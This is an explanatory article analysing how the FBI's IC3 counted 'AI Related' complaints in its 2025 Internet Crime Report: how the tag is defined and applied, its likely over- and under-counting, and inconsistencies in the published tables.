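# How the FBI counted AI-related complaints in its 2025 Internet Crime Report

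## What is the IC3, and what did its 2025 report say about AI?

The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) is the unit of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) that takes online reports of internet crime from the public. Every year it publishes the total number of complaints and the total money that complainants lost. The FBI released the 2025 edition on 6 April 2026 (Alston & Bird, 2026), and it was the first to include a section on artificial intelligence. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* opens that section with totals of 22,364 complaints and $893,346,472 in losses. Both figures are sums over complaints, so their meaning depends on who complains to the IC3 and what its staff do with the complaints.

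### Who files, and what happens next

The center began in May 2000 as the Internet Fraud Complaint Center. It took its present name in October 2003 because, according to the IC3's *About Us* page, online crimes overlap so much that people should not have to separate "Internet Fraud" from other online crimes before reporting. It received 49,711 complaints in 2001 and now receives almost 3,000 a day. The total since its founding has passed ten million.

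Anyone who believes a cyber-enabled crime has affected them may file a complaint with the IC3. According to the IC3's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this includes citizens of other countries and people filing for someone else, so the complainant (the person who files) is not always the victim. The IC3 also defines cyber-enabled crime broadly, including most telephone fraud on the grounds that almost all calls now use internet technology. The IC3 asks people on its home page to file even if they are unsure whether their case qualifies.

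The online form has fields for the complainant's details, the payments, the total loss, any known details of the offender, and an account of what happened. Complainants can paste in text such as email headers, but the IC3 accepts no attachments and collects no evidence. It tells people to keep their receipts, chat transcripts and phone bills in case an investigator wants them. Before filing, complainants confirm that the information is correct to the best of their knowledge and see a warning that false statements can lead to a fine or prison.

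Analysts at the center then review and research the complaints, give each one a single crime type, such as investment fraud, and record a loss figure for it. They forward complaints to law enforcement and partner agencies where they see fit. The IC3 does not investigate complaints itself; the agency that receives a complaint decides whether to open a case.

Much of a complaint's value to the FBI comes from combining it with others. An IC3 brochure describes grouping related complaints into referrals, which can build enough support for an investigation or prosecution. The IC3's Recovery Asset Team also uses complaints to ask banks to freeze stolen funds. In 2025 it took up 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that offenders had tried to take. Another FBI programme, Operation Level Up, used complaint data to find and warn 3,780 people caught in cryptocurrency investment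 scams, 78% of whom did not yet know that they were being defrauded. For this kind of work, a bank account number matters much more than whether the offender wrote the emails by hand or with a chatbot.

The annual report summarises the complaints the IC3 receives, so its totals leave out fraud that victims report to nobody, or only to a bank. According to the R Street Institute's *Fraud and Scams—Part 1* (2026), local police often take a report and then refer the victim to the IC3 or to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and roughly 13 to 14 percent of scam victims report to federal agencies. Even some reports made to the FBI are missing, as it cautions that its ransomware figures leave out organisations that went straight to a field office. There is also no official total to check the IC3's against. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, has pressed the FBI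 and two other agencies to produce a single government-wide estimate of how many consumers are affected by scams, and the FBI has raised objections.

The complaints also include matters that are not crimes, or may not be. Complainants report suspicions, and the crime type "Other" covers civil as well as criminal matters. Anyone who wants to add information has to file a new complaint, so one case can be counted twice, although analysts remove duplicate losses where they can.

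Year-to-year changes need the same care. Complaints of phishing (messages that pose as a legitimate company to get passwords or financial details) fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, but those from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064. Phishing of older people seems unlikely to have grown about seventeenfold in two years while phishing overall fell by about a third. A change in who files, in how many people state their age or in how analysts sort complaints seems at least as likely, though the FBI does not explain the jump.

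### The totals for 2025

The IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up from 859,532 the year before. Losses rose 26% to $20.877 billion. AI-related complaints accounted for a small part of both totals.

| | Complaints | Share of all complaints | Losses | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 100% | $20.877 billion | 100% |
| Cryptocurrency | 181,565 | 18.0% | $11.367 billion | 54.4% |
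| AI Related | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893 million | 4.3% |

"Cryptocurrency" and "AI Related" are descriptors, tags that analysts can add to a complaint in addition to its crime type. One complaint can have both tags, so the two rows overlap. The AI tag requires only that the reported information mention artificial intelligence. From here on, "AI-tagged complaint" means a complaint with this tag.

The average loss per AI-tagged complaint was roughly $39,900, about twice the $20,699 average for all complaints. Investment fraud, the costliest crime type in the report, accounts for about 70% of the AI-tagged losses, and a group of complaints with that mix would have a high average with or without AI. The gap is therefore not evidence that AI makes a given fraud more lucrative.

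The report's AI figures also can't show a trend, because its three-year comparison for older complainants marks the AI descriptor as not captured in 2023 and 2024. The FBI had been warning the public about AI before it began counting these complaints. The report's AI section links to a December 2024 notice on criminals' use of generative AI for financial fraud.

The FBI's report is fairly careful to describe the 22,364 complaints as "reporting AI-related information". The FBI worded its announcement more loosely. In the version republished by the security news site HSToday, *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, artificial intelligence "accounts for" the complaints, at a cost to Americans of nearly $893 million. (Not all complainants are American. The IC3 received complaints from more than 200 countries in 2025, which made up almost $1.6 billion of total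 losses.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* went further and described the $893 million as money that victims lost to AI-enabled fraud, which treats every complaint that refers to AI as a fraud that AI made possible.

### Six kinds of fraud

Six crime types recur in any discussion of the AI figures. The definitions below follow the FBI's own, in plainer words.

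In investment fraud, the offender uses false information to persuade people to invest, usually by promising large returns at little risk. Most of the money now goes through cryptocurrency. The scammer makes contact by text message, social media, an advertisement or a dating app, moves the conversation to a messaging platform, and steers the victim to a fake trading site that displays invented profits. When the victim tries to withdraw money, the operators demand "taxes" and fees, then disappear. Cryptocurrency investment fraud alone cost complainants $7.2 billion in 2025.

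Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud that uses hijacked or imitated business communications to redirect payments. Individuals can also be victims. In March 2025, an elderly buyer in Missouri who was about to close on a property received an email that seemed to come from the title company and gave instructions to wire more than $1.3 million. The receiving account belonged to someone whom other scammers were using to pass the money on to Hong Kong.

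Confidence or romance fraud relies on a relationship the victim believes is real, whether romantic, friendly or within the family. It includes the "grandparent" or "distress" call, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble who needs money at once. The FBI defines employment fraud as cases in which people who think they have a legitimate job lose money, or launder money or goods, through it. Extortion means getting money or property by intimidation, such as threats of violence, prosecution or exposure. It includes sextortion, where the threat is to publish intimate images. The IC3 received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025. In tech support fraud, the offender poses as technical or customer support, often from a call center abroad.

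These types overlap. A scammer may court someone for weeks on a dating app and then recommend a cryptocurrency platform, which fits the definitions of both romance and investment fraud. Each complaint gets only one crime type, so an analyst has to choose between them.

### What the FBI says AI could do

The FBI begins the AI section by saying that people have manipulated audio and video for decades, but the tools are now widely available and the results are harder to detect. It adds that criminals can produce fake profiles and personalised conversations in bulk. A passage headed "How AI Could Be Used in Frauds/Scams" then covers four of the six crime types.

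The FBI says scammers can use chat generators in business email compromise (BEC) to quickly write official-sounding emails in the style of a company's chief executive. These emails may contain a phishing link or instructions to wire funds. Scammers can also make the same request by phone using a cloned voice, which is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. The FBI adds that not all BEC tactics involve AI.

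Romance scammers use chat generators to create fake profiles and script more believable conversations. Scammers who make distress calls can use voice cloning to imitate the relative who is supposedly in trouble. The FBI sees these callers expanding from posing as grandchildren to posing as other family members and close friends, and inventing new kinds of emergency.

AI helps investment scammers partly by letting them generate thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to the target. The FBI also describes fake investment clubs that use AI-generated video and voices of celebrities, company heads and other trusted figures in social media endorsements and on video calls.

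The employment paragraph describes a different crime from the one in the FBI's definition, because the job applicant is deceiving the employer. The applicant uses a spoofed or possibly synthetic voice in an online interview, and the signs include lips that do not quite match the words or a cough that is heard but not seen. The aim generally seems to be access to the company's private network. The FBI says the dollar losses do not appear significant and gives a figure of almost $13 million. North Korea's scheme to place its own IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies looks similar from the employer's side, but the FBI discusses it under data breach, so it is unclear which crime type an employer's complaint about a fake applicant would receive.

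Tech support fraud and extortion have no paragraphs of their own, although extortion accounts for more AI-tagged complaints than any crime type except investment fraud. The closest thing to a paragraph on extortion is a link to a December 2025 warning about criminals who alter "proof-of-life" images to extort ransom for kidnappings that never took place.

The passage describes the techniques plausibly, and the FBI presumably draws on cases as well as complaints. But the "could" in the heading is important. The text below it shifts between what AI can do, what scammers "often" do, and losses with a "likely" or "reported" AI connection. For distress calls, the FBI writes only that victims "claimed" losses of over $5 million. It cites no individual case in these paragraphs, and a victim's report may not establish that AI was used. A grandmother who reports that the caller sounded exactly like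 her grandson may have heard a cloned voice or a stranger crying on a bad phone line. The FBI also doesn't give the number of complaints for any method, so readers can't tell how many of the 22,364 complaints involved a cloned voice, a fake video or a script written by a chatbot.

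## How does a complaint come to be counted as AI-related?

The complainant fills in a web form, an analyst may review it, and the complaint gets a crime type before it can get an AI tag. The outcome depends largely on what the complainant happens to write.

### What the complainant enters

As of June 2026, the IC3 complaint form has seven steps, and many of its fields are optional. People who report losing money must enter the total but can leave everything about the offender blank, according to *Report Fraud to the FBI*, a filing guide from the Justice Department's Office for Victims of Crime.

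The form doesn't ask what kind of crime took place, and none of its visible questions mentions AI. The IC3 used to let complainants choose a crime type, but FBI officials interviewed for GAO's *Consumer Protection* (2025) said people mostly chose the wrong one, which could send a complaint to the wrong place for investigation. Analysts now work out the crime type from what the complainant wrote. The officials said the IC3 could add a field for the type of scam, depending on time and cost, but analysts would still have to check the answers.

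A question about AI would presumably have the same problem, but it would still be useful. At present, a complaint that doesn't mention AI could come from someone who decided AI wasn't involved or from someone who never thought about it. A question with the options "yes", "no" and "don't know" would separate the two.

Without such a question, a reference to AI normally has to appear in free text, mainly in the description of the incident. The description is limited to 3,500 characters, or a little under 600 words of ordinary English, which is enough for a single phone call but tight for a romance scam that went on for eight months. Payments can also take up some of that space, because the form accepts up to ten individual transactions and someone who made more has to list the rest in the description or file another complaint.

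The "other information" step has three more text boxes, one that holds 5,000 characters and two that hold 1,000 each. The Office for Victims of Crime suggests pasting technical details such as email headers into the first. Pasted text can mention AI without the complainant intending it, for instance if a fake company has "AI" in its name.

The same office discourages long accounts. It tells filers to "briefly summarize" what happened in the description box, and says that payment details and the scammer's contact information matter most, while extensive information about the scam "narrative" is "not helpful". This advice is reasonable for tracing money, but it can lower the AI count, because a victim who has to shorten the story will probably keep the bank account number and leave out the caller's odd voice.

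The guide is dated February 2026 and seems to have come out in March, so it can't have affected complaints filed in 2025. The form's own instructions, as GAO described them in April 2025, were more open and called for a description of the incident, how it victimised the consumer, and anything the other fields did not cover. If many people follow the newer advice, the 2026 count could be lower than it otherwise would be, even if offenders use AI just as often.

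### What the analysts add

The IC3 tells complainants on its website that "your complaint will be reviewed", but in Appendix C of the annual report the FBI says that analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and apply "descriptive data, such as crime type and adjusted loss". It doesn't explain when a review is appropriate, how many analysts read the complaints or how many complaints they read in full. Reading in full matters more for the AI tag than for the crime type. An analyst can usually recognise an investment scam from a quick look, but the only reference to AI may be a single word near the end of the complaint.

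It is also unclear whether the annual totals include incomplete complaints. The IC3 states in its privacy policy that it takes no action on them but may keep the data.

Besides choosing the crime type, the analyst records the adjusted loss, which is the figure the IC3 keeps after reviewing a complaint. FBI officials told GAO that many complainants may overstate their losses, either to get attention faster or by mistake, and that analysts determine the actual loss from the information provided. The FBI gives no general formula for the adjustment, but it says that the IC3 converts foreign currencies into dollars when possible and that the ransomware figures exclude lost business, wages and repair costs. Both the crime type and the loss can change as investigators or analysts learn more, so the published statistics reflect the records at one point in time.

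According to Appendix B, a complaint can get a descriptor, such as the AI tag, only after it has a crime type. Descriptors are for tracking only, so the AI tag doesn't move a complaint out of investment fraud or extortion. When the FBI adds up the losses of AI-tagged complaints, it includes the whole adjusted loss of each one, however small a part AI played.

The IC3's 2016 state tables already had descriptors for social media and virtual currency, with almost the same explanation underneath as in 2025. The 2024 state tables have two cryptocurrency descriptors and none for AI, and "AI Related" appears in the 2025 tables. The FBI has added a label to an existing set of descriptors, and nothing it has published suggests that it also introduced a new way of examining complaints for AI.

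### What the definition requires

The FBI defines the AI Related descriptor as "Information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)." An analyst can apply this by reading the complaint, without listening to a recording, examining a video or knowing who the offender was. Complaints have no attachments, so the analyst could hardly examine such evidence anyway. The complainant doesn't have to be right or sure that AI was involved. A complaint that says "I think it may have been AI" meets the definition and, taken literally, so does one that says "I don't think it was AI".

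The tables in the FBI's AI section have an accurate title, "AI References". The text around them is less consistent, and a reader could easily conclude from a phrase like "likely AI-nexus" that analysts had judged how likely it was that AI played a part. But the dollar amounts in the text match the tagged totals in the tables:

| Crime type | Wording in the text | Amount in the text | Losses of AI-tagged complaints |
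|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | "reported AI-nexus" | more than $632 million | $632,041,188 |
| BEC | "involving AI" | over $30 million | $30,256,592 |
| Confidence/Romance | "likely AI-nexus" | over $19 million | $19,041,653 |
| Employment | "AI-involved" | almost $13 million | $12,550,185 |

The FBI appears to have taken all four amounts from the same tag and described them differently. The word "likely" doesn't seem to reflect any extra assessment.

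Appendix B also contains two standards that can conflict. Its general explanation says that a descriptor relates to "the medium or tool used to facilitate crime", so AI would have to be part of how the offender committed the crime. The line on AI requires only a reference to it. The FBI doesn't explain which standard prevails, though the title of the tables fits the looser one better. The FBI could have defined the AI descriptor more strictly, as it did the one for crimes against children. That descriptor covers complaints related to the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child, so a passing mention of a child would not be enough.

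### Why similar wording works better for cryptocurrency

The cryptocurrency descriptor is defined almost identically: "Information reported contains some reference to virtual currency." But it indicates what happened much more reliably than the AI descriptor does, because victims usually know how they paid. Someone who lost bitcoin had to buy it on an exchange or with cash at a kiosk, and then send it to an address the scammer supplied.

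The form also helps complainants report cryptocurrency payments. It lists "Cryptocurrency/Crypto ATM" as a transaction type and has fields for the kind of coin, the sending and receiving wallet addresses, the transaction ID, and the name and street address of any kiosk. For most coins, an investigator can look up the transaction ID in a public ledger and confirm that the payment took place. One of the two cryptocurrency descriptors in the state tables, "Cryptocurrency Wallet", may draw on the wallet fields, but the IC3 doesn't explain it.

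The offender uses AI out of the victim's sight, and the victim receives only the result, such as a polite email or a familiar voice. A chatbot's email may look no different from one that a competent person wrote, so the victim has to guess whether AI was used. Only experiments can show how often people guess correctly. The victim also has nothing like a transaction code that would let an analyst check the guess.

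The cryptocurrency tag also has false positives. A threatening email that demands bitcoin meets the definition even if the recipient deletes it and pays nothing, which may explain some of the 23,797 extortion complaints with the tag. But the offender in such a case did at least ask for cryptocurrency, whereas a complaint can refer to AI even when the offender had nothing to do with AI.

### What the FBI leaves unstated

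The FBI doesn't state who or what applies the AI tag. According to Appendix C, "descriptive data" comes from analysts, but its examples are crime type and adjusted loss. Descriptors become available after a crime type "has been selected," which sounds like a menu in an analyst's software, so a person may well choose the tag. Software could also apply the tag, or propose tags for a person to confirm.

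Other agencies already use software to analyze complaints. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told GAO that it had built a text-analysis model to find complaints about scams on person-to-person payment apps. The model picked out 3,210 in 2023, which the bureau considered likely but not definite cases. The Federal Trade Commission has started using machine learning to check whether complaints are in the right category. GAO mentioned only analysts when it described how the IC3 assigns crime types, but that was in April 2025, and GAO didn't discuss the AI tag. The IC3 must have some way to find complaints by their content, since the FBI published 2025 figures for recovery scams (10,516 complaints) and gold courier scams (about 725), neither of which is a crime type or a descriptor.

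The method matters because people and software make different mistakes. A tired analyst can miss a passing mention of AI, whereas a keyword search finds every mention of the words on its list, but someone has to choose those words. The letters "ai" occur in "email", "paid" and "said", so the search would have to look for "AI" as a separate word, and it might then match every complaint that gives the address of a fake trading site ending in ".ai". "Deepfake" and "ChatGPT" presumably count as references to AI, but a "robotic voice" is less clear. "Bot" is even less clear, since people use the word for any automated account or trading program. With hundreds of thousands of fraud complaints to search, including or excluding one common word like "bot" could noticeably change the total. The FBI has published no list of words and no examples of borderline complaints.

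The annual report also doesn't mention any check on the tags, though the IC3 may do one internally. Researchers who sort texts into categories often have two people code the same sample independently, then publish how often they agreed. Doing this with a few hundred complaints would be enough for a rough error rate.

The FBI also doesn't state whether analysts used the tag from January 2025 or went back over older complaints. If they started partway through the year and never went back, the count would be too low by an unknown amount.

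"Information reported" seems to mean what the complainant reported. The IC3 may make preliminary inquiries and add its findings when it refers a complaint to another agency, but on this reading those findings wouldn't count. For example, if an analyst connected a complaint with a group known for cloning voices, that connection alone wouldn't get the complaint tagged.

Some press accounts fill these gaps with details the FBI has not published. *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*, from the marketing news site PPC Land, states that IC3 analysts applied the tag, and only when the filer referred to AI directly. Both details are plausible, but neither is in the FBI's report. The article also concludes that the true scale is almost certainly higher than the count. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from the definition, which can also include complaints where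 the offender used no AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million in investment losses as "confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud". The FBI called them "reported", and its definition doesn't require confirmation.

### Four invented complaints

The complaints below are invented, and so are the amounts. The last column follows the literal definition in Appendix B.

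| What happened | What the victim writes | Crime type | Adjusted loss | AI tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A caller clones a daughter's voice and asks for bail money | "They copied her voice with AI" | Confidence/Romance | $9,000 | Yes |
| The same caller does the same to another family | "She was crying, but it wasn't my daughter" | Confidence/Romance | $9,000 | No |
| A fake investment site sells access to an "AI trading bot" that doesn't exist | "I paid for the AI trading bot and can't withdraw my money" | Investment | $40,000 | Yes |
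| A fake technician phones and charges for an unnecessary repair | "I asked a chatbot and it told me this was a scam" | Tech/Customer Support | $600 | Yes |

An analyst at the IC3 would have only the victims' accounts to work from. The same offender committed the same crime against both families, and their complaints get the same crime type and adjusted loss. One is counted as AI-related because the father recognised that the voice was cloned, or perhaps because he read about voice cloning the following week and made the connection. The other is a missed case, meaning a reported fraud in which the offender used AI but the complaint doesn't mention it.

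The trading bot and repair complaints are false mentions, meaning complaints that refer to AI although the offender did not use it to commit the crime. The investment site used the promise of AI to attract victims, but its operators needed only a web page showing invented profits. In the repair case, only the victim used AI, and it gave good advice.

The IC3 would tag three of these complaints, with losses of $49,600. The offender used AI in two of the complaints, with losses of $18,000, but only one of those two would be tagged. Different examples could just as easily make the tagged losses too low. If the examples included ten more families who failed to recognise the clone, the losses from complaints where the offender used AI would rise to $108,000, while the tagged losses would stay at $49,600.

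A stricter analyst could improve on this a little. Under the FBI's general description of a descriptor as a "medium or tool used to facilitate crime", the repair complaint should lose its tag, because the chatbot did nothing to help the offender. The trading bot is more debatable, since someone could argue that the promise of AI helped to bring about the crime even though no AI was involved. The FBI could settle such cases by writing a page of instructions and reviewing the 22,364 complaints it has already tagged. Rereading complaints would not recover the missed case, because the second father's complaint contains nothing about AI.

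## What do the published tables show, and do they add up?

The FBI breaks down the AI-tagged complaints by crime type in two tables, one for the number of complaints and one for losses, using the same 26 types in each. The figures for the crime types don't add up to the totals, and the FBI gives two different figures for complaints that involve both AI and cryptocurrency. The AI section contains only counts and dollar amounts, so the percentages, averages and sums that follow are calculated from the FBI's tables.

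### Where the money is

| Crime type | AI-tagged complaints | Share of all complaints of that type | AI-tagged losses | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| BEC | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech/Customer Support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence/Romance | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
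| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| 20 other crime types | 5,350 | 1.1% | $82.3 million | 1.6% |
| No listed crime type | 8,868 | 3.7% | $94.8 million | 16% |
| Total | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

The row "No listed crime type" is the total minus the 26 crime types, and it does not appear in the FBI's tables.

Investment fraud makes up 71% of AI-tagged losses but only 19% of AI-tagged complaints. BEC is second in losses, with 3.4%. Extortion has the second-highest number of complaints, but the average loss per complaint is less than $1,700, presumably because many people report a threat without having paid.

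Even among investment complaints, 94% have no AI tag. The FBI takes the gap between AI-tagged and total investment losses as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, but the tables alone can't confirm this. The AI share is much lower for BEC (0.5%) and phishing (0.4%). Offenders in both rely heavily on written messages, so the low shares could mean that offenders seldom use AI or that victims seldom notice it.

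The FBI's figure of over $5 million for distress calls doesn't match any row in the tables, and the FBI doesn't say that all of those complaints mentioned AI. The FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report* gives a similar figure for "emergency scams", with 357 complaints and $2.7 million in losses, when the IC3 had no AI tag. The $5 million may therefore cover all distress scams, with or without AI.

### What the average hides

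Investment fraud explains most of the gap between the average AI-tagged loss (about $39,900) and the overall average ($20,699). Without investment complaints, the averages are about $14,500 for AI-tagged complaints and $13,100 for all complaints.

Within investment fraud, AI-tagged complaints still had a higher average loss, about $145,100 compared with $118,500 for all investment complaints. If every AI-tagged complaint with a listed crime type had involved the average loss for that type, the losses would have totaled about $667 million. The actual total was $799 million, and investment complaints account for $116 million of the $132 million difference.

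This is weak evidence that AI made those investment frauds more lucrative. A few very large losses could produce much of the difference. People who lost a great deal may also write longer complaints, which gives them more chances to mention AI.

The average is also a poor measure of a typical victim's loss, because the IC3 divides total losses by all complaints, including those with no loss. In 2024, according to the FBI, only 256,256 of the 859,532 complaints reported an actual loss. About 70% reported none, so the median (the middle value when complaints are ranked by loss) was $0. The average was $19,372 across all complaints and about $65,000 across those that reported a loss.

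The FBI's 2025 report doesn't give the number of complaints that involved a loss, either overall or for AI-tagged complaints. Most of the 22,364 AI-tagged complaints may have involved no loss.

The IC3's state pages partly show how uneven the losses are. In Alabama, the IC3 counted 191 AI-tagged complaints with losses of $6,655,440, or about $34,800 each. According to the IC3's cryptocurrency page for the state, 74 of these also involved cryptocurrency, with an average loss of about $88,600. The other 117 complaints had losses of $95,902 in total, or roughly $820 each. The statewide average is far from both figures, and the $820 average may itself combine many complaints with no loss and a few with substantial losses.

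A single large complaint can also distort a category's total losses. The FBI lists only 63 AI-tagged complaints about copyright and counterfeiting, 2.6% of all complaints of that type, but they account for $10.1 million, or 38% of the losses. It seems more likely that one or two companies reported very large losses than that all 63 victims lost about $160,000 each.

### Older people and minors

People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 AI-tagged complaints (14% of the total), with losses of $352.5 million (39% of the total). Minors (17 or younger) filed 355, with losses of $126,391.

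| Age of complainant | AI-tagged complaints | Share of the group's complaints | AI-tagged losses | Average per AI-tagged complaint | Average per complaint of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and over | 3,143 | 1.6% | $352.5 million | $112,200 | $38,500 |
| 17 or younger | 355 | 2.7% | $126,391 | $356 | $986 |

Complaints from minors are more likely than those from older people to mention AI, but the losses are very small. Older people have more savings to lose, and investment fraud accounts for 45% of their losses across all complaints. Extortion accounts for 39% of minors' complaints. The FBI doesn't break down either group's AI-tagged complaints by crime type, so it is unclear whether minors mention AI more often because they face different crimes or because they recognise it more readily.

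Dollar losses are also a poor measure of harm to minors. The FBI's AI tables include 214 complaints also tagged as sexual abuse or exploitation of children, with combined losses of $9,866. An offender who threatens a 14-year-old with a fabricated nude picture may do serious harm without taking any money.

Stating an age is optional, and about 22% of all complaints have none, so complainants under 18 and those 60 or older may have filed more AI-tagged complaints than the table shows. The FBI gives no separate AI figures for complainants aged 18 to 59. Together with those who gave no age, they account for the remaining 18,866 AI-tagged complaints and $540.7 million.

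### The crime types don't add up to the total

Under the FBI's rules, every tagged complaint has exactly one crime type, so the crime types in the AI tables should add up to 22,364 complaints and $893,346,472.

The listed crime types add up to 13,496 complaints and $798,559,009 in losses. That leaves 8,868 complaints (40% of the total) and $94,787,463 in losses (11%) without a listed crime type.

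The FBI's other tables have the same problem to different degrees:

| Group | Complaints without a listed crime type | Share of the group's complaints | Losses without a listed crime type | Share of the group's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Related | 8,868 | 40% | $94.8 million | 11% |
| All complaints | 240,145 | 24% | $582 million | 2.8% |
| Aged 60 and over | 33,779 | 17% | $277 million | 3.6% |
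| Cryptocurrency | 17,340 | 10% | $165 million | 1.5% |
| 17 or younger | 537 | 4% | $500 | Almost 0% |

The FBI's 2024 tables have a similar gap, with no crime type listed for 207,667 complaints, also 24% of that year's total.

The missing complaints are probably those classed as "No Lead Value", a crime type that appears on the IC3's state pages but not in the national tables. For Alabama, the IC3 lists 1,128 of these complaints, with $0 in losses. When they are included, the state's crime types add up to 9,934 complaints, two short of the FBI's total of 9,936. For Alabamians aged 60 and over, the IC3 lists 72 "No Lead Value" complaints, and including them brings the sum to exactly the reported total of 2,057.

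The FBI used to include this row in its national tables. Its *2018 Internet Crime Report* lists 36,936 "No Lead Value" complaints, again with no losses. SC Media's *FBI fielded roughly $2.7 billion worth of Internet crime complaints in 2018* (2019) described them as crimes that couldn't be categorised because the complaints were incomplete. At some point before the 2024 report, the FBI dropped the row but kept the complaints in the total.

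"No Lead Value" would also make the gap consistent with the FBI's rules. The IC3's cryptocurrency page for Alabama lists 86 complaints of this type, so analysts can evidently add a descriptor to a complaint that has "No Lead Value" in place of an ordinary crime type. If they can also add the AI tag to such complaints, every AI-tagged complaint could have exactly one crime type, and the FBI would have left one type out of its table.

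The share without a listed type is much higher for AI-tagged complaints than for complaints in general. This may be because some complaints mention AI, even at length, but give an investigator nothing to follow up. Someone might write that an AI is reading their thoughts, or complain about a chatbot's answers without describing a crime. This is a guess, because the FBI has published nothing about the content of these complaints. If it is right, analysts couldn't identify a particular crime in up to 40% of the complaints in the headline count.

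The losses are harder to explain. "No Lead Value" complaints have $0 in losses in the 2018 national table and on the Alabama pages for 2024 and 2025, so they can't account for $94.8 million. In Alabama, losses for the listed crime types add up to within a dollar of the state's 2025 total. For minors, they add up to within $500 of the total. Yet the AI-tagged complaints without a listed type have average losses of about $10,700.

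Some complaints with real losses must therefore be missing from the crime-type rows for another reason. They may come from people abroad or people who gave no state, since neither would appear on a state page. Analysts may also not have assigned a type to some of them before the FBI produced the tables.

Investment fraud accounts for most AI-tagged losses however the missing $94.8 million is classified. Its share is 71% if none of that money belongs to investment fraud and 81% if all of it does. Its share of AI-tagged complaints is much less certain, and could be anywhere from 19% to 59% depending on what the 8,868 missing complaints are.

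### Two figures for AI and cryptocurrency

The number of complaints with both the AI tag and the cryptocurrency tag should be the same whether one starts with the AI complaints and picks out those involving cryptocurrency or does it the other way round. The FBI gives two different answers:

| Where the figure appears | Complaints with both tags | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| AI tables | 7,623 | $658,714,247 |
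| Cryptocurrency tables | 8,712 | $741,639,787 |
| Difference | 1,089 | $82,925,540 |

The missing crime types might explain this mismatch. The FBI may have built the AI tables only from complaints with a listed crime type, which would leave all other complaints out of the cryptocurrency row in those tables. The AI row in the cryptocurrency tables would still include every complaint with both tags.

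This is possible only if the difference is smaller than the group of complaints without a listed type. It is smaller on both measures, at 1,089 complaints against 8,868 and $82.9 million against $94.8 million. The difference also fits within the 17,340 cryptocurrency complaints and $165 million that have no listed type.

The figures for people aged 60 and over differ in the same direction. The FBI's tables for that group show 42,271 cryptocurrency complaints with losses of $4.347 billion, but the cryptocurrency section gives 44,555 complaints and $4.432 billion. The difference of 2,284 complaints and $85 million is again no larger than the amount missing from the group's crime types.

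The hypothesis passes these checks, which could have ruled it out, but that doesn't prove it. If it's right, AI-tagged complaints make up only 6% of the cryptocurrency complaints without a listed type but half of their losses, averaging about $76,100 each, compared with $5,100 for the others. A few very large losses could produce that result, but it would be quite a coincidence. The AI-tagged complaints also couldn't be ordinary "No Lead Value" cases, since Alabama's 86 such cases have no losses.

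Different definitions of cryptocurrency are a less likely cause. The FBI's national report evidently combines the two cryptocurrency descriptors in the IC3's state tables, because Alabama's losses under them add up to exactly the $93,813,940 that the FBI reports for the state. The AI tables could have left out the wallet descriptor, but it covers more than half of Alabama's cryptocurrency complaints, while the national figures for complaints with both tags differ by only about an eighth.

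The FBI may also have produced the tables on different dates. Between two sets of tables for people aged 60 and over, tech support fraud gains one complaint and $149,200, while threats of violence loses one complaint and the same amount. It seems that an analyst reclassified a single complaint between the two versions, or that someone corrected one table and forgot the other. The cryptocurrency section contains a larger discrepancy, with losses from 61,559 investment complaints given as $7.228 billion in one place and $7.278 billion in another. This could be a late revision or a typing error.

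Different dates alone don't fully explain the mismatch, because the totals of 22,364 AI-tagged and 181,565 cryptocurrency complaints are the same throughout the report. If analysts added or removed many tags between versions, the FBI must have updated these totals everywhere but left some detailed rows unchanged.

The underlying records are probably more consistent than the report. For Alabamians aged 60 and over, the IC3's page for that age group and its cryptocurrency page both give 474 cryptocurrency complaints and $33,993,901 in losses. This suggests that the mismatch arose when the FBI compiled the national tables, and that the FBI could correct them without rereading any complaints.

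Whichever national figure is used, complaints that also involve cryptocurrency account for most AI-tagged losses but a minority of AI-tagged complaints. Their share of losses is 74% according to the AI tables and 83% according to the cryptocurrency tables, and their share of complaints is 34% or 39%.

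## How much AI use do victims fail to notice?

The FBI thinks many victims don't notice when scammers use AI. Investment fraud complaints that referred to AI had losses of $632 million, out of more than $8 billion for all investment fraud complaints. The FBI describes this gap as "demonstrating that many victims do not realize" how much scammers may be using AI. iTnews takes the same numbers as a sign that most victims can't recognise AI's role, and SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* calls the $893 million in losses from AI-enabled fraud "a floor, not a ceiling".

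All of this may be true, but the gap doesn't show it. An investment complaint without the AI tag may come from someone who missed the AI or from someone whose scammer didn't use any, and the FBI's tables don't separate the two. If the IC3 had used the tag in 2018, years before scammers could get a chatbot to write convincing messages, almost no investment complaint would have had it. The FBI's reasoning would then imply that nearly every investment victim that year had overlooked AI.

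The IC3 received 72,984 investment complaints in 2025, of which 4,356 have the AI tag. Very different amounts of AI use fit those two numbers:

| If offenders used AI in | Complaints with AI use | Share of those complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tagged complaints | 4,356 | 100% |
| Half of all investment complaints | 36,492 | 12% |
| All investment complaints | 72,984 | 6% |

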